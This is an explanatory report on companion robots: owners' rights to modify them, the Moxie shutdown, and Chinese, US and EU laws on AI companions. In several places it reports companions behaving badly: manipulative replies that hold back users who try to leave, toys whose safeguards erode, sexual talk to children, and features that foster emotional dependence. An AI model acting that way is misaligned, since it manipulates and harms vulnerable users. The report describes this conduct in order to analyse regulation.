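Other toy makers had been more relaxed from the start. Lego accepted hobbyists' software for its Mindstorms robot kits as long as the programs' names didn't include Lego's trademarks. Tiger Electronics sealed the processor of its Furby pet in resin to discourage tampering, but when somebody began selling a modification, the company decided that people could do what they liked with their Furbies. Scientific American suggests that Tiger could be this relaxed because it did not rely on selling extra software. Sony did, so it had a commercial reason to object to free programs, whether or not they harmed anyone.

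### What US law allows now

The DMCA's ban is still in force, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. The current set, published in the Federal Register (2024), runs until October 2027. None is specifically for companion robots, so an owner has to find one that fits.

Suppose Ruth's grandson wants to work on her reminder robot, but its software is behind a digital lock. The exemption for consumer devices lets him get past the lock to diagnose, maintain or repair the robot. "Repair" means restoring it to its original specifications, including any changes the maker has authorised. He could fix a reminder that had stopped working, but the exemption would not cover deleting the code that texts Anna, even if Ruth had asked him to.

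Another exemption, for voice assistants, does allow owners to remove software or run other programs. Ruth's robot meets two parts of the definition because it sits in her home and takes spoken orders. The third part requires that the device be designed primarily to run a wide variety of programs. A companion robot that runs only its maker's software would probably not qualify, though it might if the maker opened an app store.

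Owners of cars, boats and tractors have more freedom. They can bypass a lock for the "lawful modification" of a vehicle's functions, though the exemption is expressly not a defence under other laws, such as transport and environmental rules. A modified tractor can do far more damage than a tabletop robot, so the same approach could work for companions. Copyright law would let owners make changes, and safety law would prohibit those that are too dangerous.

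Another exemption covers good-faith security research, so an engineer who bought a companion robot could get past its locks to look for security flaws. This gives outsiders a limited legal way to check a maker's claims about privacy.

These exemptions cover only the act of getting past a lock, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) explains, and the Librarian has no power to exempt anyone from the ban on distributing tools for doing so. The NTIA, a federal agency that advises on the exemptions, complains that this makes it unclear when an owner may get help from someone else. Ruth can't program, so a right to repair the robot is of little use unless her grandson or a repair shop can exercise it for her.

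The current exemptions are up for renewal, and the head of the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend keeping all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and needs a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That exemption could matter to hospitals with a PARO seal, which is a medical device in the United States. On 1 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices is fair use (Weld, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*, 2026). The ruling should help the exemption's supporters, whose first comments are due on 7 December.

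### The end of Moxie's servers

Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006, but the early dogs could keep working because their software was on a card inside them. Moxie, which taught children social and emotional skills, relied on the servers of its maker, Embodied, for its conversations. AppleInsider explains that running a large language model inside a device takes expensive hardware. It argues that Embodied should have thought about this earlier, because a robot that did more of its own processing could have kept its core functions.

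Embodied announced its closure late in 2024. According to Aftermath's summary of the questions and answers Embodied e-mailed to families, Moxie would probably stop working within days, and the company would offer no refunds or repairs. Parents still paying in instalments would have to deal with the lender. Embodied did not know whether anyone would take Moxie over. It had still been selling the robot, so some children were about to lose one they had only just received.

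Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that parents proposed several rescue plans. Some offered to pay subscriptions far above anything Embodied had considered, while others suggested publishing the technology or even buying the company. The plan to publish went ahead. In December, Embodied said that some of its former engineers were working on OpenMoxie, a program that would replace the servers and run on a computer in the family's home. The news site OSnews reported that the source code would also be public.

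Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, told families to install a final update before the servers closed on 30 January 2025. The update could take an hour, and without it a Moxie could not connect to the new program, OpenMoxie. A robot left in storage until after the closure would have missed the update, so its owner could not have switched to OpenMoxie later.

Embodied had no support staff left, so the letter referred people with questions to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. In the Robots Around the House forum thread *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, an owner of two Moxies planned to buy a laptop the next day, hoping to save the progress made in the robots' "missions". Another owner realised with an hour left that it was too late to save theirs.

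According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie kept some of the original activities, including the daily missions and reading. When Embodied released the program, the company was still looking for a permanent home for Moxie and had no news of one. Embodied left any later repairs or new features to volunteers.

### What parents became responsible for

Under Embodied, a large team shaped how Moxie cared for children. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 20 people were developing content, including specialists in neuroscience, psychology and child development. Outside advisers included people from the charity Autism Speaks. The robot also acted tired and went to sleep if a child tried to do too much with it at once. Embodied's letter makes the owner fully responsible for running OpenMoxie and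 does not mention whether this limit still works.

Embodied used to deal with the supplier of Moxie's language model. A parent who connects OpenMoxie to a commercial model becomes the supplier's customer, and the letter makes owners responsible for complying with "third-party agreements". OpenAI, for example, leaves it to toy companies to keep children safe, but Moxie no longer has a toy company behind it.

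Parents can also change what the robot does. AppleInsider noted before the release that OpenMoxie would allow new features and changes to how Moxie works. A mother could add the exercises her son's speech therapist recommends, which Embodied would not have done for one child. She can also read the published code, while a family choosing an ElliQ can't see its full list of locked rules. But the same access would let a separated father instruct the robot to ask his daughter what her mother says about him. Embodied had no stake in the parents' quarrel and could have refused to build such a feature.

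It is harder for parents to check what the robot says to a child than to change it. A parent who tests it with a few awkward questions could easily miss the gradual weakening of safeguards that PIRG found in talking toys, and would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the instructions. Embodied doesn't claim that OpenMoxie meets any consumer-protection rules, so parents have no official test result to rely on.

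OpenMoxie also leaves monitoring to the family. Setting it up involved disconnecting the robot from Embodied's app for parents, and someone at home now has to notice if a conversation goes wrong. Because the server is on the family's own computer, a parent with the right skills may be able to see more than before. That could reassure the parents of a six-year-old, but a twelve-year-old who confides in the robot might reasonably object.

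### What current contracts forbid

Most makers of current companion robots don't want owners to go nearly this far. SwitchBot sells AI pet robots called KATA Friends, which respond to speech. Its user agreement reserves all rights in the software to SwitchBot and its licensors. It also forbids users to bypass any "content protection mechanism", or to delete, change or add to programs on computer networks without permission.

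Those clauses are not well suited to a robot. The first is in a list of promises about content that users upload, and the second seems to be aimed at hackers. It is debatable whether either would bar an owner from installing her own software on a pet she had disconnected from the internet. The penalty is much clearer. SwitchBot can end the service immediately and without notice if it decides that a user has broken its rules.

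An owner can lose the service without altering anything. After a 15-day free trial, SwitchBot suspends the functions covered by the agreement unless the user buys a plan. One plan offers "permanent usage rights" to the software, but the agreement has no provision for SwitchBot closing or switching off its servers. The company may also change the agreement at any time and treats continued use as acceptance, although it promises that changes to a plan won't affect people already using it.

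The agreement is more permissive about gifts. If Anna activated a KATA pet and gave it to Ruth, the software service would transfer to Ruth, and Anna could no longer use it. Ruth would be both owner and user, and nobody else could cancel her plan. With ElliQ, by contrast, the family carer keeps an app.

The limits on four current companions differ quite a lot:

| Companion | What an owner or user may change | What the maker forbids or discourages |
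|---|---|---|
| Sony's newer aibo | Its actions, with Sony's free tools | Programming its emotions, character or moods |
| ElliQ | Goals, which the user can decline | Unauthorised modification, because the warranty excludes any damage it causes |
| CODE27 | Content filters, for adults | Bypassing the safety filters |
| KATA Friends | The service plan | Bypassing content protection or altering networked programs without permission |

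Sony's division between actions and character seems the most useful for a care robot. Ruth's family could add a reminder about the bins but couldn't make the robot cruel. The division isn't perfect, because an action can also do harm. A robot dog that barked whenever Ruth opened the fridge would be a nuisance even if its character hadn't changed.

### Keeping a companion running without its maker

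A locked robot follows its care rules only as long as its maker can pay to run it. A shutdown can be dangerous as well as sad. If the maker of Ruth's robot closed and its servers went down overnight, the texts about missed glasses of water would stop, and Anna might take the silence to mean her mother was drinking enough.

A robot with open software can keep working after its maker closes, but then nobody guarantees how it behaves. A repair firm could test one version of the software and guarantee it for a fee. But in Europe, a business that substantially modifies a product may take on the manufacturer's legal duties, which few firms would accept for a few hundred old robots.

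One possible answer is escrow, which businesses already use for software they depend on. The maker deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it to customers if the maker fails or ends support. Moxie's owners had no such arrangement. They were lucky that former employees were willing to write OpenMoxie and that the servers stayed up long enough to send out the last update. With escrow, the code would have been available even if no employees had helped.

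However, the code alone would not be enough. A robot may accept instructions only from servers that have the maker's digital keys, so the deposit would have to include those keys. Anyone who obtained them could try to send altered software to thousands of homes. The maker could reduce that risk by requiring someone to hold down a button on the robot before it accepted a new server. A licensed language model could not go into the deposit, because it belongs to the supplier. Deposits also go out of date. With a robot updated as often as ElliQ, a copy from the spring might not work in the autumn.

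Creditors could also reasonably object that the code may be the most valuable thing a failed company owns, and that a buyer might pay less for it if the public already has a copy. Most users would be better off with a buyer who kept the service running than with a free program that needs a laptop and a patient relative to help run it. The escrow company could wait a month or two for a buyer before releasing the code, as long as somebody paid for the servers in the meantime.

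Makers could instead promise a minimum support period when they sell the robot. Buyers would understand this more easily than escrow, and could compare a robot with two years of guaranteed service to one with five. But a bankrupt company can't keep the promise unless it has put money aside. If the servers cost $8 a month for each robot, two years of service would cost $192, almost a quarter of Moxie's $800 price. A large company could absorb that more easily than a start-up, so requiring this promise might leave buyers with fewer companions to choose from. It would also only postpone the loss for a child or a person with dementia who still wanted the robot when support ended.

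A cheaper safeguard would be to keep the most important functions inside the robot. US copyright rules for video games suggest that restoring them after the servers close would be difficult. For home use, owners may alter a game to bypass a closed server that checked whether they were allowed to play, but only if the game doesn't need copyrighted content that was stored on the server. Even a similar exemption for robots would not have given Moxie's owners the conversations that Embodied's servers supplied.

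Ruth's water reminder runs on a timer that needs no language model or server, so her robot could keep reminding her after the maker had gone. The maker could use its last message to warn Anna that the texts were about to stop. Ruth would still lose her conversations with the robot, and she might miss those far more than the reminders.

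## Laws that neither maker nor user can waive

Makers wrote nearly all of the care rules in the earlier cases and can rewrite them. Governments have now begun to impose care rules too. A maker cannot drop these government rules to please a customer, and often the customer cannot waive them either.

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services (services that imitate a person) are the most detailed of these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

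### Whom the Chinese rules cover

The final text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated in full, applies to AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. This includes care, companionship and support through text, pictures, sound, video or similar means. The text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

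The rules apply whether or not a product has a body. A compliance guide on the legal site Mondaq, *当AI成为“陪伴者”* (2026), lists several robots among the products covered, including LOVOT, a Japanese robot pet. A talking humanoid such as UBTech's U1 clearly fits the definition. LOVOT is more doubtful because it doesn't talk, and so is PARO, a robotic seal, because it imitates an animal and not a person. The guide also warns that a "work assistant" could be covered if it remembers an employee's moods and keeps up a relationship over many conversations.

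The largest platforms acted before regulators had settled such questions. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, closed their user-made characters around the July deadline. Users had about ten days' notice. Some mourned characters they had trained for years to talk like a dead relative or partner. The Measures do not ban such characters for adults, so the companies went further than required, much as Luka did with Replika after the Italian order.

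It is less clear which company has to obey. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*, point out that the final text dropped the draft's definition of a provider and does not distinguish the company that serves the user from the one that supplies the model. They propose putting most duties on the company that serves the user, and holding the model supplier responsible for a companion's harms only if it knew, or should have known, about the risky use and did nothing. The distinction matters for products like Kumma, the talking bear, whose maker and model supplier each controlled only part of what it said.

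The Measures protect only the public in China, so a Chinese maker could sell the same robot in another country without the safeguards it must include at home. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the Measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

### The bans on dependence and manipulation

Article 8 bars providers from excessively pandering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that harm their real relationships. It also bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese firm, thinks the second ban covers pushing users towards unsuitable purchases or investments.

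The wording of the first ban is ambiguous. Just Security reads it as forbidding either dependence or damage to relationships, but City-Yuwa's translation joins the two, so a regulator might have to prove both. Requiring proof of both would give the loneliest people the least protection. If Ruth, the 81-year-old widow from the earlier examples, had no friends left, a maker could claim that her dependence on its robot had not damaged any relationships.

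Article 10 closes part of this gap. It forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction. It does not mention damage, but a regulator would have to show what the company intended. Few companies would state in a planning document that they want users to become dependent, though a target for daily hours of use might be almost as strong evidence of that aim.

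In a November 2026 commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, Chen Zihan argues that rules on content cannot prevent emotional manipulation, because messages that are each acceptable may add up to it. It is fine for a robot to tell Ruth once that it missed her, but if it says so every time she comes home from seeing a friend, she may start going out less. A filter that checks one reply at a time would not detect this pattern. For this reason, the Measures regulate the service's design as well as its content.

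Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before they launch it, when they add features, or when new technology changes it significantly. They must also do so once the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check for the assessment. According to Just Security, the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence and covers it only indirectly, for instance through figures on how long people use the service.

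The rules for minors are much firmer. Nobody may offer a person under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or any similar intimate relationship, and other companions need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. Providers must also build a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let parents receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending. Just Security reports that when the newspaper Beijing Daily tried the minors' mode on ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang, only four characters were left, all teachers or homework helpers. Children can still get around the minors' mode by registering with an adult's phone or identity number.

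### Emergencies, reminders and leaving

Every user must give the provider their age and other necessary information, such as the name of a guardian or emergency contact. If the provider finds that a user is extremely distressed, the companion must calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, for example from suicide, or if they face or have suffered a major financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly tell the guardian or emergency contact.

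Article 13 has no exception for a user who says no, so to comply, ElliQ's maker would have to change its policy of always asking the user's permission. The article requires providers to protect privacy while they look for danger, but does not specify what to do when the two conflict. Calling the emergency contact could also make things worse if that person were stealing Ruth's savings, because the robot would be reporting the theft to the person responsible.

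Outside emergencies, the Measures protect Ruth's privacy from her family. Unless another law allows it, a provider may not give her conversations to a third party without clear consent from the person entitled to give it. Even if her daughter Anna had bought the robot, Anna would presumably still be a third party, since the data concerns the robot's user. Ruth can also copy or delete her chat history.

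Article 18 requires providers to take effective steps to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI service, not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this prominently, for instance in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind all users to watch the time, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties this reminder to users who show signs of dependence.

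When a user asks to stop by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly end the service and may not hold the person back by continuing the conversation. The manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would break this rule if "I think I'll log off now" counts as asking to leave, which it plainly should. What has to stop is less obvious with a robot. Ruth might want her companion to be quiet for the evening but still remind her about her heart drug at nine, so the maker would need separate commands for stopping conversation and stopping reminders.

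The Measures require a provider that closes a service to tell users in advance if it can. Moxie's owners would have benefited from this rule, but it does not require anyone to keep the servers running or release the code.

### What happened to the draft rules for older users

The agency's December 2025 draft had a stronger section on older users, including a ban on companions that pose as their relatives or as other people with a particular connection to them. The final text omits this ban, but English-language guides to the draft, such as CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, describe it, so a reader could easily mistake it for current law.

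| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a relative or someone close | Banned for older users | Banned only for minors, as a virtual intimate relationship |
| Emergency contact | Required from older users and minors at registration | Necessary information for users generally |
| Danger to an older user's life, health or property | Tell the contact and offer help | Covered by the general rule, which applies to serious cases at any age |
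| A user says they will attempt suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and tells the contact |
| Other help for older users | None specified | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |

Several of the protections therefore now apply to all users, but the human takeover was removed entirely. The new duties to guide and warn older people are easier to meet than the ban would have been, since a large-print leaflet might satisfy part of them.

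Dong and Wang criticise the final text for sorting users only by age, which gives the special guidance to a healthy 70-year-old but not to a 40-year-old with a serious mental illness. They suggest that providers assess each user's mental state before unlocking the most immersive features, as banks check whether an investment suits a customer. This would direct help to the people who need it, but Ruth would have to answer a chatbot company's questions about her mental health before she could use those features.

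Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, would extend the protection to advertising. He told Legal Daily (2026) in July that makers of companion robots should not promise to "cure loneliness" or replace family affection, because they cannot prove such claims. He also argued that companies should not be able to reduce their liability by blaming a machine's "autonomous behaviour".

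### California and New York

American states have written narrower laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

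Neither California's nor New York's definition depends on whether the companion has a body. California excludes a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, but only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response. ElliQ sustains a relationship and is certainly designed to provoke an emotional response, so California's law probably covers it. It also seems to have all three features in New York's definition. PARO has no language, so it would fall outside California's law.

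The duties differ in detail:

- **Telling users it is a machine.** In California, an operator must do this if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human. New York requires it at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.
- **Suicide and self-harm.** Both states require a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California operators must publish theirs and, from July 2027, report on it every year.
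- **Minors.** California operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A toy like Kumma, which described sexual topics aloud, might not break that rule, because it had no screen.

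The California and New York laws differ most in who can sue. In California, anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, enforcement is up to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A family there might still sue under other laws, such as product liability.

The Chinese Measures rely on regulators for enforcement, though they also require providers to handle complaints. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000). That equals the maximum penalty for two days of violations in New York, and about a fifth of the price of the most expensive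 U1. The power to stop the service is a greater threat than the fine, particularly to a company with millions of users.

No American state has a law like China's general ban on making adults dependent, according to Just Security. Oregon and Washington come closest for children. From 1 January 2027, their laws will restrict reward loops and messages in which a companion acts as though the child were abandoning it. Miko 3's old response to a child's goodbye might have violated such a rule.

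In January 2026 Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind SB 243, introduced a bill that would ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years. The European Union has already adopted a toy safety regulation that requires makers to consider risks to children's mental health, but it does not apply until August 2030.

### Europe's vulnerability ban and its rule on modified machines

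The EU's AI Act doesn't have a separate category for companions. Han Kun reported in April 2026 that some members of the European Parliament wanted to classify them as high-risk, which would bring much heavier duties. For now, the most relevant provision is a ban, in force since 2 February 2025, on AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

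If a companion learns that Ruth gets confused in the evenings and waits until then to sell her a costly upgrade, it is exploiting a weakness connected with her age and distorting her behaviour. A single payment of €10 would hardly be significant harm, but emptying her savings would be. The effect is enough for the ban to apply, without proof that the maker intended it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than the Chinese fines.

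Another EU law, the Machinery Regulation, covers people who alter a robot and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties, such as assessing the risks and preparing the technical documents. A software change can count as a substantial modification, but only if the original maker had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also be serious enough to need new protective measures.

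A repair shop that made a humanoid walk faster would probably become its manufacturer under the regulation, but changing the robot's jokes would not have that effect. The regulation exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use, such as a hobbyist with a robot dog. The exemption may not cover Ruth's grandson, because he would be altering her robot for her use. Some companion robots may not count as machines under the regulation, because it excludes household appliances and some other electrical goods that come under separate EU safety rules.

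### One request under three sets of rules

Ruth is lonely and asks her companion robot to pose as her late husband, George, using his voice and his pet name for her. She also asks it never to remind her again that it is a machine. She is of sound mind and understands what she is asking for.

China's draft rules would have forbidden the impersonation, but the final rules leave the maker free to agree or refuse. If it agrees, it must avoid encouraging dependence, which will be difficult when the character is George, Ruth's husband for decades. China's Civil Code also lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of his likeness, so Anna might object even though Ruth has agreed.

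Separate Chinese rules on "digital humans" may eventually help to settle this. China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026) reports that they would require explicit consent to copy somebody's face or voice, and Han Kun adds that they deal with the interests of the dead. The rules were still a draft when Chen Bing wrote about them for Yicai in August 2026. Because they define a digital human as a figure in a non-physical environment, they would apply to George on a tablet, but perhaps not to a silicone robot with his face.

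In China, the maker cannot grant Ruth's other request, because Article 18 makes no exception for a user who would rather not know. It leaves some choice about how to tell her, so an effective permanent label on the screen might replace a spoken announcement. The two-hour reminder about time must also stay. Ruth's request might even bring her more reminders, because a provider could take it as a sign of dependence.

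California's companion law does not forbid the impersonation. It requires the maker to tell Ruth that George is a machine only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking he is human. No reasonable person would mistake a talking lamp on a table for a human, so the maker could drop the notice in that case. A convincing voice on the telephone is a harder case. Ruth arranged the deception herself and may not be misled, but the test is whether a reasonable person would be, and the law does not specify how much that person knows about the arrangement.

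If the notice is compulsory, Ruth might not be able to waive it. Under California's Civil Code, people can waive a law intended solely for their benefit, but "a law established for a public reason cannot be contravened by a private agreement". Ruth could argue that the notice exists only for her benefit, but the state could reply that the public has an interest in machines not passing as people.

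The suicide protocol applies no matter what Ruth signs. If she tells the companion that she wants to be with George again, she may mean that she misses him or that she wants to die. A companion that stayed in character as George and replied "I'm waiting for you" could be dangerous, so the maker would have to let the protocol interrupt the role.

New York's rule on reminders is simpler. George may speak, but the notice must come at the start of a conversation (required at most once a day) and again every three hours if the conversation is long. The law has no exception for adults who ask the operator to leave the notice out.

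In the EU, posing as George is lawful unless it meets all the conditions of the vulnerability ban. The ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness, so a regulator would probably have to rely on Ruth's age. Comforting her also does not meet the condition of significant harm. The case would be much stronger if "George" told her to stop taking her heart drug or to cut off Anna. The AI Act also requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. That duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. People must be told no later than their first interaction, but nothing requires the provider to tell an adult again, so the maker could tell Ruth only once.

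| Place | Posing as George | Stopping every reminder that it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| China | Optional for the maker; unclear whose consent it needs | Forbidden, though the form of the notice is flexible |
| California | Optional under the companion law | Optional if the companion is obviously a machine; unclear for a convincing voice |
| New York | Optional under the companion law | Forbidden |
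| European Union | Optional, unless it exploits her age and is likely to cause significant harm | Optional after the first notice, which the maker can skip if the fact is obvious |

### Do these laws treat adults as wards?

Ruth could fairly object that none of this is the government's business. She knows that George is dead. People talk to photographs and gravestones, which carry no warning labels. A reminder during a comforting conversation may hurt her without telling her anything new. On this view, the law protects a competent widow as if she were a child, because of her age or because strangers think her grief is unhealthy.

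Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York. Xin concludes that the American laws let users decide how their relationships with AI develop, leave them to bear the consequences, and intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide. The Chinese rules, in Xin's reading, start from the user's vulnerability and treat the relationship as part of a wider network of social ties and values.

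The usual reply is that the rules bind sellers. Ruth breaks no law in any of these places by asking for George, and the Chinese Measures penalise providers, not users. She can even cover the label with tape. The company earns money from her attachment and knows far more than she does about how its product encourages it. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua (2026), expects the Measures to push companies away from maximising immersion and user loyalty. Consumer law often works this way. Customers usually can't waive electrical safety rules either, and few feel that those rules treat them like children.

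The reply is convincing for the bans on manipulation and on obstructing people who want to leave. Hardly anyone wants a companion that pleads with them not to go. If makers could obtain waivers, they would put one in every set of terms and conditions, and Ruth would give up her protection against manipulation by accepting the terms, without really agreeing to be manipulated.

This argument is less convincing when the user wants what the seller may not provide. A limit on what companies can sell also limits what Ruth can buy, and the people who lost characters modelled on dead relatives felt that limit even though no rule was addressed to them. The duty to tell an emergency contact goes further because it acts directly on the user's life. If Ruth had lost money through a foolish but legal investment, she might not want her robot to tell Anna.

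Lawmakers could allow a narrow waiver for the machine notice while keeping the other protections. Ruth might request it outside the conversation with "George", so the character could not talk her into it, and renew it every few months. The maker would have to restore the notice if she seemed to believe that George was alive. This would respect her decision while she could still make it, but it would depend on the maker noticing her confusion, even though doing so would end a service she was paying for.
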